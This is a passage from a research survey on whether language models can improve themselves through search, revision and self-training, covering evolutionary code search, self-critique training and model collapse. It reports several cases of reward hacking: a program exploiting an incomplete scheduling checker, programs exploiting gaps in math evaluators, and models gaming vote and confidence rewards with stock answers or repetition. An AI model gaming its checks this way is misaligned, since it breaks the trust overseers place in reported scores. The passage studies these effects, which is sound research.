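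For the uncertainty inequality, a bound in mathematical analysis, all of the methods lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers reformulated the problem to cover a wider class of functions, all of the methods they ran reached 0.3482. The original search therefore accounts for about 5% of the total improvement, and the other 95% became available only after people changed the problem. This is one case, and exploiting the new formulation still required a search.

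Building on earlier programs seems to help on some problems. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tested a loop that keeps only the best program so far and asks the model to improve it. Using a fixed open model with 20 billion weights, the loop produced about 7,000 circle-packing programs in under five hours and beat AlphaEvolve's score by 0.005%. It also did better than repeatedly editing the original program. On the problem about sets, the two approaches did about equally well, and both fell short of AlphaEvolve.

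More elaborate procedures sometimes perform better. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system, which uses islands, outperformed the open-source systems ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets. But such rankings can depend on how many times each system runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three procedures 40 times each with the same model. On a task about planning data transfers, the procedure with the lowest expected score from a single run had the highest expected score from the best of 40 runs.

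Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined the edits in 121 search runs to see where the gains come from. Typically, about 30% of the lines that a model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier. They also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their numerical constants with a standard optimiser, using only 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best one from the whole run. This suggests that much of the later search was tuning constants, less efficiently than the optimiser did.

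None of these studies gives a general figure for how much the search procedure contributes, but they suggest that repeated attempts with a good evaluator account for much of the gain. They also suggest that the choice of problem can matter more than the design of the loop.

### Testing the ranking of checkers

Chen and colleagues rank formal verifiers such as Lean above execution feedback, which includes tests and benchmarks. Below these come learned judges, such as language models that score answers, and then a model's opinion of its own work. Higher-ranked checkers tend to go with stronger gains, which the researchers call "a qualitative pattern" rather than a measured law.

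They place FunSearch and AlphaEvolve at the top two levels, which fits the pattern. For the bottom level, they cite an experiment by Bentley DeVilling in which models criticised and rewrote their own text for ten rounds without outside information. The amount of change from one version to the next fell by 55%, but it rose again after a single verification step in the third round. These results show how much the text changed, but not whether it improved.

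Checkers at the same level can differ a great deal. In one of Oved and colleagues' tasks, a program had to schedule 100 database transactions as efficiently as possible. The evaluator checked that the schedule was consistent but not that it included every transaction. In 2 of 40 runs, one of the search procedures found a program that scheduled only one transaction and scored more than four times as high as any previous result. A single run of that procedure would have had a 95% chance of missing the flaw.

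A circle-packing evaluator is also ordinary code, but it can check everything that matters, because a packing is valid as long as the circles stay inside the square and don't overlap. Even so, Beck and colleagues had to add checks to the evaluators for their mathematical problems after programs exploited gaps in them. How much of the task a checker covers seems to matter as much as its level in the ranking.

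The Navier–Stokes proof is a less clear example of revising against an automatic checker. Lean verified it, but OpenAI says the proof was translated into Lean after the 88-hour search. During the search, the agents could run code and read each other's messages, and staff redirected them. OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents also used a proof checker. If they didn't, the search reached a correct proof with much of its guidance coming from models' judgements of their own and each other's work, which the survey ranks near the bottom.

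The ranking may therefore be a better guide to which results people can trust than to how a system can find them. A proof checker rejects every flawed proof, even one that needs only a small repair, whereas AlphaEvolve's scores show which of two imperfect programs is better. Gains are also easier to demonstrate when a sound checker exists, so part of the pattern could reflect which successes people can recognise.

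### What the model keeps after the search

These systems show that a model with unchanged weights can reach previously unknown results, given enough attempts and a sound checker. Searches like Beck and colleagues' provide the clearest evidence, because the weights stayed fixed and the evaluator could score every program. But the search improves only the stored program, so the same model would start a new problem with no more ability than before.

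A discovery can still help with the next one if someone puts it in the model's context, which is weak self-improvement in Yudkowsky's terms. OpenAI's agents, for example, used the solution for fluids without viscosity in their work on Navier–Stokes.

One obvious response is to update the model's weights during the search. Beck and colleagues tried this by making small random changes to a model's weights, scoring the programs that each altered model wrote, and moving the weights towards the changes that worked best. On circle packing, the average program improved but the best program got worse. Repeatedly sampling from the unchanged model gave better results, and their keep-the-best loop did better still. They point out that training can raise the average score while making an exceptionally good program less likely.

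That may be a weakness of their particular training method. TTT-Discover, which trains its model during the search, got a better bound than theirs on another problem, Erdős' minimum overlap (0.380876 against 0.380882). But its model was six times as large, so it is unclear whether the training or the model's size made the difference.

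## Training a model on its own revised answers

Developers can also use search or revision to produce a better answer, then train the model to give that answer on its first attempt. Researchers use "amplification" for the extra computation that finds the better answer and "distillation" for the training. If the improved model then produces still better answers, developers can repeat the cycle.

### Amplification and distillation

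The idea is older than today's language models. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, used it to train a neural network to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The network learned to predict the moves of a slow search program that ran 10,000 simulations before each move. Without running any simulations itself, the network became about as strong as the program, winning 87 of 162 games against it.

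The researchers then used the network's predictions to steer the search towards promising moves. The steered search won 97% of its games against the original one. Doubling the original's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. The researchers could then use the stronger search to train a stronger network, and use that network to improve the search again.

Anthony and colleagues point out that the network's improvement in each round is limited by how much better the search plays than the network guiding it, and by how much of that advantage the network learns. Once the search finds no better moves than the network, the network has nothing more to learn from it. The rules of Hex give a reliable result for each game, as the rules of chess do for AlphaZero.

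*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version for tasks with no such result. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, several copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the replies. The model learns to give the combined answer directly, so its copies can help with harder questions in the next round. In the experiments, a hand-written program replaced the person on five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. But the program always split the questions correctly, so the experiments don't show whether a person or a model could do so on realistic problems.

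Self-critique is another possible amplifier, with revised answers doing the job that the search did in Hex.

### Training on answers and on corrections

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the cycle to written reasoning in *STaR*. They had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, write out its reasoning for thousands of questions, and kept the reasoning that ended in the known correct answer. They then trained the model on this reasoning and repeated the process until its scores levelled off.

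The basic loop stalls when the model stops solving new questions, because a failed question supplies no training data. To use those questions, Zelikman and colleagues showed GPT-J the correct answer to each one and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint and trained the model as if it had found the reasoning unaided. On CommonsenseQA, the five-option test that Huang and colleagues later used, GPT-J reached 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a model 30 times its size. However, the researchers selected reasoning only by checking its final answer against the answer key, and a model can reach the right option through bad reasoning.

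*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model to correct its own answers, whereas STaR trained a model to answer. The researchers first imitated STaR by collecting cases in which Gemini 1.5 Flash had corrected a wrong answer and training the model on those. They also tried pairing the model's wrong answers with right ones. Their own method, SCoRe, worked much better than either. The table converts their results on 500 competition-style maths problems into fix and break rates.

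| Training | First attempt | After one revision | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Paired wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Kumar and colleagues found two reasons why imitation failed. A model trained on a fixed collection of old mistakes gets better at fixing those, but its own mistakes also change during training. And a model can score well on the training problems by writing the best first answer it can and leaving it unchanged, so it never learns to revise.

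SCoRe uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so the model practises on its own current mistakes. The first stage rewards correct second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's, so reward can rise only if the revisions improve. The second stage rewards both attempts, with a bonus for making a wrong answer right and a heavy penalty for making a right answer wrong. Training uses an answer key to assign rewards, but the finished model revises without one.

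Most of the improvement in revision came from a fall in the break rate, the share of correct answers that revision made wrong, from 30% to 2.3%. Revision also improved accuracy more than resampling did. With 32 solutions per problem, a vote over separate attempts added 7.4 points to accuracy, while using half of the solutions to revise the other half added 10.5. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of revision, so later rounds might have worked less well.

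When a control model was rewarded only for its first attempts, its first-attempt accuracy rose to 61.8%, slightly above SCoRe's, but revising its answers lowered accuracy to 59.4%. This matters for recursion because the model got better at answering without learning to revise its own answers usefully.

### The generation-verification gap

A model without an answer key has to choose its own training data. *Mind the Gap* measures how much its choices are worth with a quantity called the generation-verification gap:

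gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, 40 of them correct. It keeps the 50 that it judges to be correct, and 30 of these are. The kept answers are 60% accurate, compared with 40% for the full set, so the gap is 20 percentage points. If training reproduces the kept answers faithfully, the model's accuracy should rise by about as much. A relative version divides the gap by the room for improvement, which is 60 points here, giving one third.

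The researchers measured the gap in open models with up to 72 billion weights. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. On maths problems, the smallest models had a gap of zero or below with almost every way of asking for a verdict, so filtering their answers had no effect or made them worse. Among larger models, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in their original training, at least when the model reasoned before giving a score.

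The gap also depended on the task. Qwen2-72B, the largest model in its family, answered 41% of a set of factual questions correctly, and filtering added less than one point. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised its accuracy from 8.8% to about 26%. Smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing on sudoku, which suggests they were too weak to check a finished grid, even though that check is easy.

Four models with 7 to 72 billion weights filtered their answers to school maths problems, trained on the ones they kept, and repeated the cycle. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for all model sizes. Presumably each model had learned to write mainly answers that would pass its own filter, so the filter no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. Part of the first round's gain in the two smaller models came from better formatting, as in the experiments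 on format repair.

More recent work complicates the result on factual questions. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could confirm a fact before they could state it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to state the old ones before they lost the ability to confirm them. The researchers saw a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models, which could recognise some older stock-index prices and basketball scores that they couldn't recall.

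These findings are consistent with the near-zero gap in *Mind the Gap* because Davidson and colleagues gave each model a candidate answer to judge, whereas a model that filters its own answers can only keep what it has written. Recognising the right name doesn't help if the model never produces it. Davidson and colleagues also found that after they taught the models a changed fact, the models stated the new answer but often confirmed both the new one and the old. This is a risk for self-training, because such a model would be poor at filtering out outdated training data.

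### Revising and training with the same model

*Beyond Self-Consistency* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison between a self-critique loop and training on its results. Its method, test-time recursive self-improvement (TT-RSI), uses no answer key or vote.

Its revision prompt contains the question, the model's latest solution, labeled "a previous attempt", and the instruction "Please solve the problem independently." The model isn't told to criticize the solution and can reuse it, change parts of it or start again. In tests with Qwen3-4B on two sets of competition problems, ten revisions of this kind raised average accuracy from 53.8% to 63.6%. Telling the model to check and correct the solution gave 60.4%, and showing only the previous final answer gave 59.3%. Accuracy fell to 50.6% when the prompt showed a solution to a different problem instead, so a longer prompt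 alone can't explain the gain.

The loop also did better than resampling. By its fifth attempt, it was more accurate than a vote over ten separate attempts and had generated 69% fewer tokens. With equal numbers of tokens, its accuracy was about 2 points higher.

To move this gain into the weights, Wu and colleagues train the model to imitate a better-informed copy of its original self. Call the current model's first solution *a*₁ and its revision *a*₂. The student is the model in training, and the teacher is a frozen copy of the model from before training began. The student writes some text, and at each point training moves its probabilities for the next token closer to the teacher's. A loss is a measure of how far apart those probabilities are, which training tries to reduce. The method has two main losses:

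| Loss | The student sees | The teacher sees |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | The question | The question and *a*₁ |
| Revising | The question and *a*₁ | The question and *a*₂ |

The answering loss teaches the model to write on its first try the answer it would have written after seeing an earlier attempt. The revising loss teaches it to improve an answer more in a single revision. In a third, supplementary loss, the student sees only the question, while the teacher sees *a*₂. This loss gives the most weight to the places where seeing *a*₂ instead of *a*₁ changes the teacher's predictions. After each update, the improved student writes a new *a*₁ and *a*₂.

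The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition maths problems. The last row shows the strongest rival method, which trains a model on its majority answers and then takes a vote. It generates the same number of tokens as TT-RSI does for its ten revisions.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, first attempt | 34.8% | 55.8% | 60.1% |
| Original model, ten revisions | 39.7% | 64.3% | 66.3% |
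| Trained model, first attempt | 42.0% | 61.9% | 64.2% |
| Trained model, ten revisions | 50.5% | 69.6% | 72.2% |
| Vote-trained model with a vote | 44.7% | 65.8% | 67.6% |

The smallest model did better on its first attempt after training than it had after ten revisions before training. The two larger models achieved about two-thirds to three-quarters of the gain from revision on their first attempt after training. Revision still helped all three models after training.

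### What the theorem predicts

Wu and colleagues also prove a theorem about an idealised form of this training, in which the student matches its targets exactly at every update. If training uses only the two main losses, the student's first attempt after *n* updates has the same distribution as attempt *n* + 1 of the original model, and each of the student's revisions is equivalent to *n* + 1 revisions by the original model.

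The invented model from earlier starts at 60% accuracy and levels off at 80%. After three ideal updates, its first attempt would be 71.6% accurate, a level the original model reaches only after three revisions. Its second attempt would be about 77.3% accurate, matching the original model's eighth. More updates would bring both attempts closer to 80%, but not above it.

The limit exists because the teacher is always the original model, so every target depends on how that model revises. The supplementary loss makes training approach the limit faster but does not change it. Once first attempts reach the limit, further revision adds nothing on average. If revision lowers the original model's accuracy, the theorem predicts that training will lower it too.

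This kind of training compresses a long chain of revisions into a shorter one. In one competition problem, a stick has one red end, and someone repeatedly picks a piece at random and breaks it in half. The task is to find the expected length of the red-end piece after five breaks. After *n* breaks there are *n* + 1 pieces, so the next break halves the red-end piece with probability 1/(*n* + 1). The expected length is therefore 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 × 7/8 × 9/10, or 63/256, of the original length. The original Qwen3-4B reached this answer on its eleventh attempt, and the trained model reached it on its second. Wu and colleagues chose the example to illustrate their theorem, so it isn't evidence of how often training shortens the chain.

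### Whether the training added new ability

The smallest model's results seem to go beyond compression, because 50.5% is far above the 39.7% the original model reached after ten revisions, but the comparison is inconclusive. The theorem's limit is the accuracy after endless revisions, and the original may still have been improving after ten. Nobody has reported where it would have levelled off.

For Qwen3-4B, the original model's fix and break rates on two of the five problem sets imply an accuracy limit of roughly 65.4%. The trained model averaged 67.4% on the same two sets after ten revisions. That is only 2 points above the limit, and similar estimates in the study were off by up to 1.8 points. The result is therefore consistent with either compression and a little noise or a small gain in ability. Running the original model for a hundred revisions instead of ten would be a better test.

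On six of the 30 problems in AIME 2026, Qwen3-4B's most common answer over 64 attempts was wrong. Training raised its accuracy on those six from 5.7% to 12.8%, and its most common answer became right on two. A vote among the original model's answers could not have achieved this, because it would have picked a wrong answer on all six. But the original model had already answered some of these attempts correctly, so training may only have made rare right answers more common. The number of problems on which the most common answer was right stayed at 24, so two others must have gone from right to wrong.

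The theorem doesn't strictly limit the real system, because real training isn't exact. In the idealised version, the revising loss alone would leave first attempts unchanged, but in practice it raised Qwen3-4B's first-attempt accuracy on AIME 2026 from 65.0% to 69.4%, probably because the model uses the same weights to answer and revise. Such side effects could take a model past its original limit or keep it from reaching it.

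The most important question for recursion is whether the improved model helps produce the next improvement. Wu and colleagues compared their usual method, in which the current model writes *a*₁ and *a*₂, with a version in which the original model always writes them. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B after ten revisions.

| | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 76.7% | 50.5% |
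| Original model writes the solutions | 74.4% | 47.7% |
| Current model writes the solutions | 83.3% | 51.5% |

Training with solutions from the original model left the revised answers slightly worse than they were without training. Training with solutions from the current model improved them by nearly 7 points on AIME and 1 point on HMMT, another competition. This creates a feedback loop, because each update improves the model that produces the next training material. However, the loop operates within a single run of 100 updates, and the teacher never changes. The researchers did not make the trained model the new teacher and repeat the procedure, which would have tested whether the limit can be raised.

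Some of the gains carried over to other problems. Qwen3-4B gained an average of 2.4 points on three other competitions after training on AIME 2026, and 3.1 points after training on HMMT 2026. This was roughly 40% to 50% of the gain from training directly on the target competitions, which was about 6 points. The transfer is evidence that the model learned a more general skill than memorising answers, though all of the tests were competition maths.

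The main results come from models trained separately for each competition, on that competition's test questions. The training didn't use the correct answers, but it repeated each AIME question about 100 times. The experiments covered only one family of models, with at most 8 billion weights. It is unclear whether the method would help a much stronger model, or a model working on problems that take days instead of minutes to solve.

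### Training a better critic

If a model's way of revising sets the limit, a better critic might raise it. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) observe that mistakes are easier to find with a correct solution to compare against. They show a model a wrong attempt and a reference solution, and record its criticism. They then train the same model to give similar criticism without the reference, so it needs this outside signal only during training.

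Over 20 rounds of criticism and revision, Qwen3-8B solved 20.6% of one set of hard maths problems with an untrained critic and 27.4% with the trained critic. With the trained critic, accuracy kept rising over the 20 rounds instead of stalling early. On the hardest of a set of science questions, accuracy was 2.1% with an untrained critic and 21.0% with the trained one. Qwen3-235B, a model about 30 times as large, reached 8.0% on the same questions without a critic.

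Wu and Raghunathan then trained the model that writes the solutions. They put the critic's feedback in its context and rewarded it for reaching the known correct answer. They began with a model that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve. Its first-attempt accuracy, measured without the critic, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The same number of extra steps of ordinary training produced no gain.

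Practice at revising, with rewards still based on the answer key, seems to have produced most of the improvement in first attempts. Across both sets of problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained critic and to 29.8% when the model criticised itself during training. The critic made more difference after 20 rounds of revision, when the scores were 43.3% and 39.4%. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) similarly found that training small models only to judge their own solutions improved their answers about as much as training them to write solutions, and also shortened their reasoning.

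Better criticism led to better first drafts in these results, which supports one step of the case for recursive self-improvement. Evidence that better writers lead to better critics, which recursion also requires, is still missing. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that stronger writers would produce harder mistakes for the next critic to learn from, but they trained only one round.

### Two cycles with no outside judge

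Lee, Xu and colleagues did run a second round in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026). Their method, MASS, is for open-ended research tasks with no answer key, such as testing a trading strategy on market data and writing a report. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, does the work, judges it and plans how to do it better.

In each cycle, the model first writes a plan for a team of copies of itself, saying what each copy does and what it must return. The team carries out the task, and the model compares the result with its best so far and revises the plan. Once the model has settled on a plan, the team does each task 18 times, and the model ranks the results. The researchers then delete the plan from the prompt and train the model on the records of the 15 best runs, so that it learns to organise the work without being told how. The first cycle used 119 records from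 eight tasks.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which took no part in the two cycles, compared the models' work on three tasks held out from training. Excluding ties, they preferred the once-trained model to the original in 53.9% of comparisons, the twice-trained model to the original in 69.9%, and the twice-trained model to the once-trained one in 60.8%. The second cycle brought a larger gain than the first, which is consistent with a ratio *r* greater than 1.

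The model also got better at improving itself, although it trained only on records of doing tasks. Its verdicts agreed with the outside judges' 73% of the time at first, 91% after one cycle and 93% after two. When the original model carried out both its own plans and those of the model trained for one cycle, the trained model's plans won 64% of comparisons. Of all the experiments here, this one comes closest to a system whose gains make it better at improving itself.

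This is still thin evidence that the gains are growing. Three tasks are very few, and equal increases in win rate don't necessarily reflect equal increases in ability. The judges' preferences may depend on how a report reads as well as on whether its research is sound. Results on public benchmarks were mixed. The model's score for machine-learning research rose from 1.58 to 2.40, but its score for data science barely moved, from 0.473 to 0.482, and its score on Terminal-Bench, which tests practical computer tasks, fell from 37.3% to 35.2%. Lee and colleagues also report that the score per output token was 1.2 to 1.6 times the original on four research benchmarks, but a model can achieve that partly by writing less.

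Some of the gain clearly comes from a change of habit. The original model handed work to a copy of itself without being told to in 1 of 110 runs. It did so in 48 runs after one cycle and in 87 after two. This habit can be very useful, but a model can acquire it only once, and most runs already use it after two cycles, so a third would gain less from it.

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) also measured two rounds, on a task with an automatic checker. It tracked how many problems the model could solve if the checker picked the best of its attempts. On easier problems, the first round of training added 6.4 points and the second added 2.3. On harder ones, the gains were 3.2 and 3.9 points. The second gain was therefore about 0.4 times the first on easier problems and 1.2 times the first on harder ones. Since the model and method were the same, a single ratio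 above 1 is weak evidence that gains will keep growing.

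## What happens when self-training is repeated

The self-training experiments described so far mostly ran for two or three rounds. When researchers continue for longer, the gains usually stop, and performance sometimes falls well below its starting level. The outcome depends heavily on how the model's outputs are selected for training, and the simplest experiments don't select them at all.

### Training on unfiltered text

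Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models can deteriorate when each generation trains on the previous generation's text. They called this model collapse. Rare material tends to disappear first. Suppose one in every thousand words a model writes is "heron", and its successor trains on a sample of 1,000 of those words. The chance that the sample contains no "heron" is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A successor trained from scratch on that sample will never write the word, so no later generation can learn it.

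Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They analysed linear regression, a simple statistical model, and found that error grew in proportion to the number of rounds if each round's output replaced the earlier data. If the output was instead added to the earlier data, including the real data, round *i* added only about 1/*i*² as much error as the first. The total error (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on) therefore never exceeds about 1.65 times the first round's error. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues showed that a good enough checker can also prevent collapse by selecting which outputs to train on.

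Much of the early work on collapse used small models. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with OLMo-2, a family of capable open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In each round, the model wrote a billion tokens and then trained on them. It began each passage either without a prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document. The table shows the average score on six benchmarks.

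| Model and opening text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, none | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7 billion, 3 tokens | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 |
| 7 billion, 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| 13 billion, none | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13 billion, 3 tokens | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| 13 billion, 64 tokens | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 |

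The average fell in every round of every run. Training on a billion tokens from an existing corpus raised the smaller model's average to 60.6 and left the larger model's at 65.3, so extra training alone did not cause the decline. The average fell by only about half a point per round, and three rounds are too few to tell whether it would have kept falling.

Nakamura and colleagues also sorted the smaller model's text by how predictable it was to the model, and trained on only one third of it. After one round the averages were between 59.5 and 59.9, about the same as at the start. Predictable text isn't necessarily correct, so this doesn't test whether a reliable checker would prevent collapse. The researchers conclude that the gains from successful self-training probably come from pipelines that people designed, which "inject external intelligence into the loop". This describes STaR, which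 used an answer key, but some of the largest gains have come from a signal that the model produces itself.

### Training on the majority answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the answer key with a majority vote. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Reinforcement learning then rewards the attempts that match the label, and the updated model votes again. On AIME 2024, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2%. The model trained on the test questions, but without their answer key. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) later measured an average gain of 20.4 points from majority-vote training across seven models and five benchmarks.

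Self-training can make a model more accurate than its first majority vote. In one test, a smaller Qwen model's single answers ended up more than 20 points more accurate than its original majority answers. Part of the reason is that a wrong label still gives many attempts the right reward. If the answer to a question is 7, for example, the model might make ten attempts and give 3 three times, 7 once and six other wrong answers once each. The majority vote then makes 3 the label. Training wrongly rewards the three attempts that gave 3 and wrongly withholds a reward from the one that gave 7, but it correctly withholds a reward from the other six. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, 92% of the rewards were correct even though only 37% of the labels were.

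This can't be the whole explanation, because in the example every attempt that earns a reward is wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that another part of the explanation is that all questions share the same weights. In a batch of 64 or more questions, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Wrong labels on different questions mostly cancelled out because they pushed the weights in unrelated directions, while correct labels pushed in a common direction. Flipping 30% of correct rewards at random left the average direction intact. When a similar share was flipped according to response length, the errors no longer cancelled, and the average update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

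Wilson and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen3-4B on identical questions, one using majority votes as the answers and the other using the true answers. After 20 updates, the accuracy of single answers on 500 separate maths problems had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true answers. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes, but to 84.5% with true answers. Training on votes had mostly brought the model's single answers closer to the majority answers it could already produce.

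### How a wrong majority reinforces itself

Repeated voting can be harmful when the model returns to the same questions. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive the effect of an idealised update. If the majority answer has probability *p*, an update changes it to

*cp*/(*cp* + 1 − *p*)

where *c* is a number greater than 1 that depends on how far training lets the model move. In other words, each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by *c*. Suppose *c* is 1.5, and a model gives a wrong answer, A, 40% of the time and the right answer, B, 35% of the time. With enough attempts, A wins the vote, and the update makes it likelier still.

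| Updates | A (wrong) | B (right) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 29.2% | 20.8% |
| 3 | 69.2% | 17.9% | 12.8% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 1.5% | 1.1% |

The model starts out giving the wrong answer, A, 40% of the time and the correct answer, B, 35% of the time. Repeated self-training raises A to 97.5% and lowers B to 1.5%, so the model agrees with itself more while its accuracy falls. The procedure amplifies whichever answer is ahead, so if the starting percentages had been swapped, B would have reached 97.5%. TT-RSI is less exposed to this loop because its teacher never changes.

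When two answers start almost level, chance can decide between them. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) found that, on multiple-choice questions, the noise in a few early votes often settles which answer wins. In the runs that continued for 300 updates, one answer reached a probability of 95% on 1,792 questions, and no other answer later overtook it on any of them.

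*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual maths problems across three models and classed 21.6% as degraded by training and only 0.7% as newly learned. The damage was concentrated in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, which got worse on 53.8% of the problems in one benchmark, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Yet Llama's average accuracy on that benchmark rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Many of the degraded problems probably lost only a little accuracy, but the average would not show the serious losses either.

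These results are compatible with those of Wilson and colleagues, who trained a model briefly on a varied stream of questions and expect errors to build up if it is trained repeatedly on the same ones. A model can settle on a wrong answer to one question while changes to its shared weights improve its answers to others, at least for a time.

### When agreement stops tracking accuracy

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 maths problems with five rewards that used no answer key. One was based on the majority vote, and the other four measured the model's confidence in its own text. With all five, accuracy on problems outside the training set rose and then fell. The majority-vote reward kept rising after accuracy began to fall. Tuning the settings delayed the decline, but even with the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through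 the problems.

The rewards failed in different ways. One multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which favours short answers, and the model's answers became too brief. Two others averaged the model's uncertainty over the text, and the model lowered that average by repeating itself.

A model can win a majority vote even more simply by giving the same answer to every question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) saw Qwen2.5-Math-7B do almost this when trained on the same 17,000 problems. Its accuracy on separate tests peaked after 400 to 600 updates. Then its agreement with itself jumped and its accuracy collapsed. It was writing nearly random text followed by a stock final answer that had almost nothing to do with the question. A copy trained with true answers kept improving gradually past the point where the first one peaked.

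Small sets of questions seem to be safer. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on 128 problems or fewer caused no collapse in 600 updates, while training on 512 or more did. In one test, they used 32 problems on which nearly all of the model's majority answers were wrong. The model became fixed on those wrong answers, but its scores on other competitions still improved. He and colleagues suggest that training on so few problems changes the model only locally. Small sets aren't always safe, though. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that training on 279 programming problems with a confidence reward lowered accuracy on those same problems from 16% to 10%.

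Several remedies make the reward less dependent on the current model's judgments. *Co-rewarding* (2025) separates the reward from the model being trained and reports less collapse. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an outside tool to check answers before the vote, so a popular wrong answer can lose. Another approach has the model check its own answers, but only on tasks where checking is easy. He and colleagues tried this on puzzles that require an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. After about 200 updates, the model's verdicts became less accurate as it learned to exploit its own checking. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles the model solved kept rising.

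### Letting the model grade itself

Essays and advice have no single final answer to vote on, so a model has to grade them. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), one model wrote answers, scored them and trained on the resulting preferences. The experiment ran for three rounds, and the model got better both at following instructions and at judging answers. Its answers also grew longer. The paper notes that estimates of quality tend to rise with length, so some of the gain may reflect the judges' preference for longer answers.

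*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a step in which the model also judged its own judgements, to train a better grader. After two rounds, the average score it gave had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. When the model compared two judgements of the same answer, it had come to prefer the one that gave the higher score almost every time. If nearly every answer gets close to full marks, the loop can continue, but the scores carry less and less information about which answers to learn from.

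### Collapse under a correct reward

Chen and colleagues trace model collapse and similar failures to loops that rely on weak signals. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, found that performance also collapsed when the reward came from running the model's programs, which should be a reliable check. Qwen-2.5-7B attempted competitive programming problems and earned a reward when its program worked. In a single run of 200 updates, with the problems and reward unchanged, its success rate rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 updates and then fell almost to zero.

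The height of that peak is doubtful. Scores at single steps reached 100% in other runs, which suggests that each score was calculated from only a few problems. The fall is better supported, because Lin repeated the experiment with several random starts and two model sizes. In the main tests, the model trained for ten stretches of 20 updates, each starting where the last had ended. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's average success rate at the end of the tenth stretch.

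| Training method | Final success rate | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 5 |
| Basic method, stopping each stretch near its peak | 22.2% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 5 |
| GRPO, stopping each stretch near its peak | 17.0% | 3 |

GRPO is a common method that compares each attempt's reward with the average for attempts at the same problem. It helped the model keep more of its gains from one stretch to the next. Within a stretch, the success rate still ended about 17 points below its peak, as it did with the basic method. Penalising the model for moving too far from an earlier version didn't prevent the collapse either.

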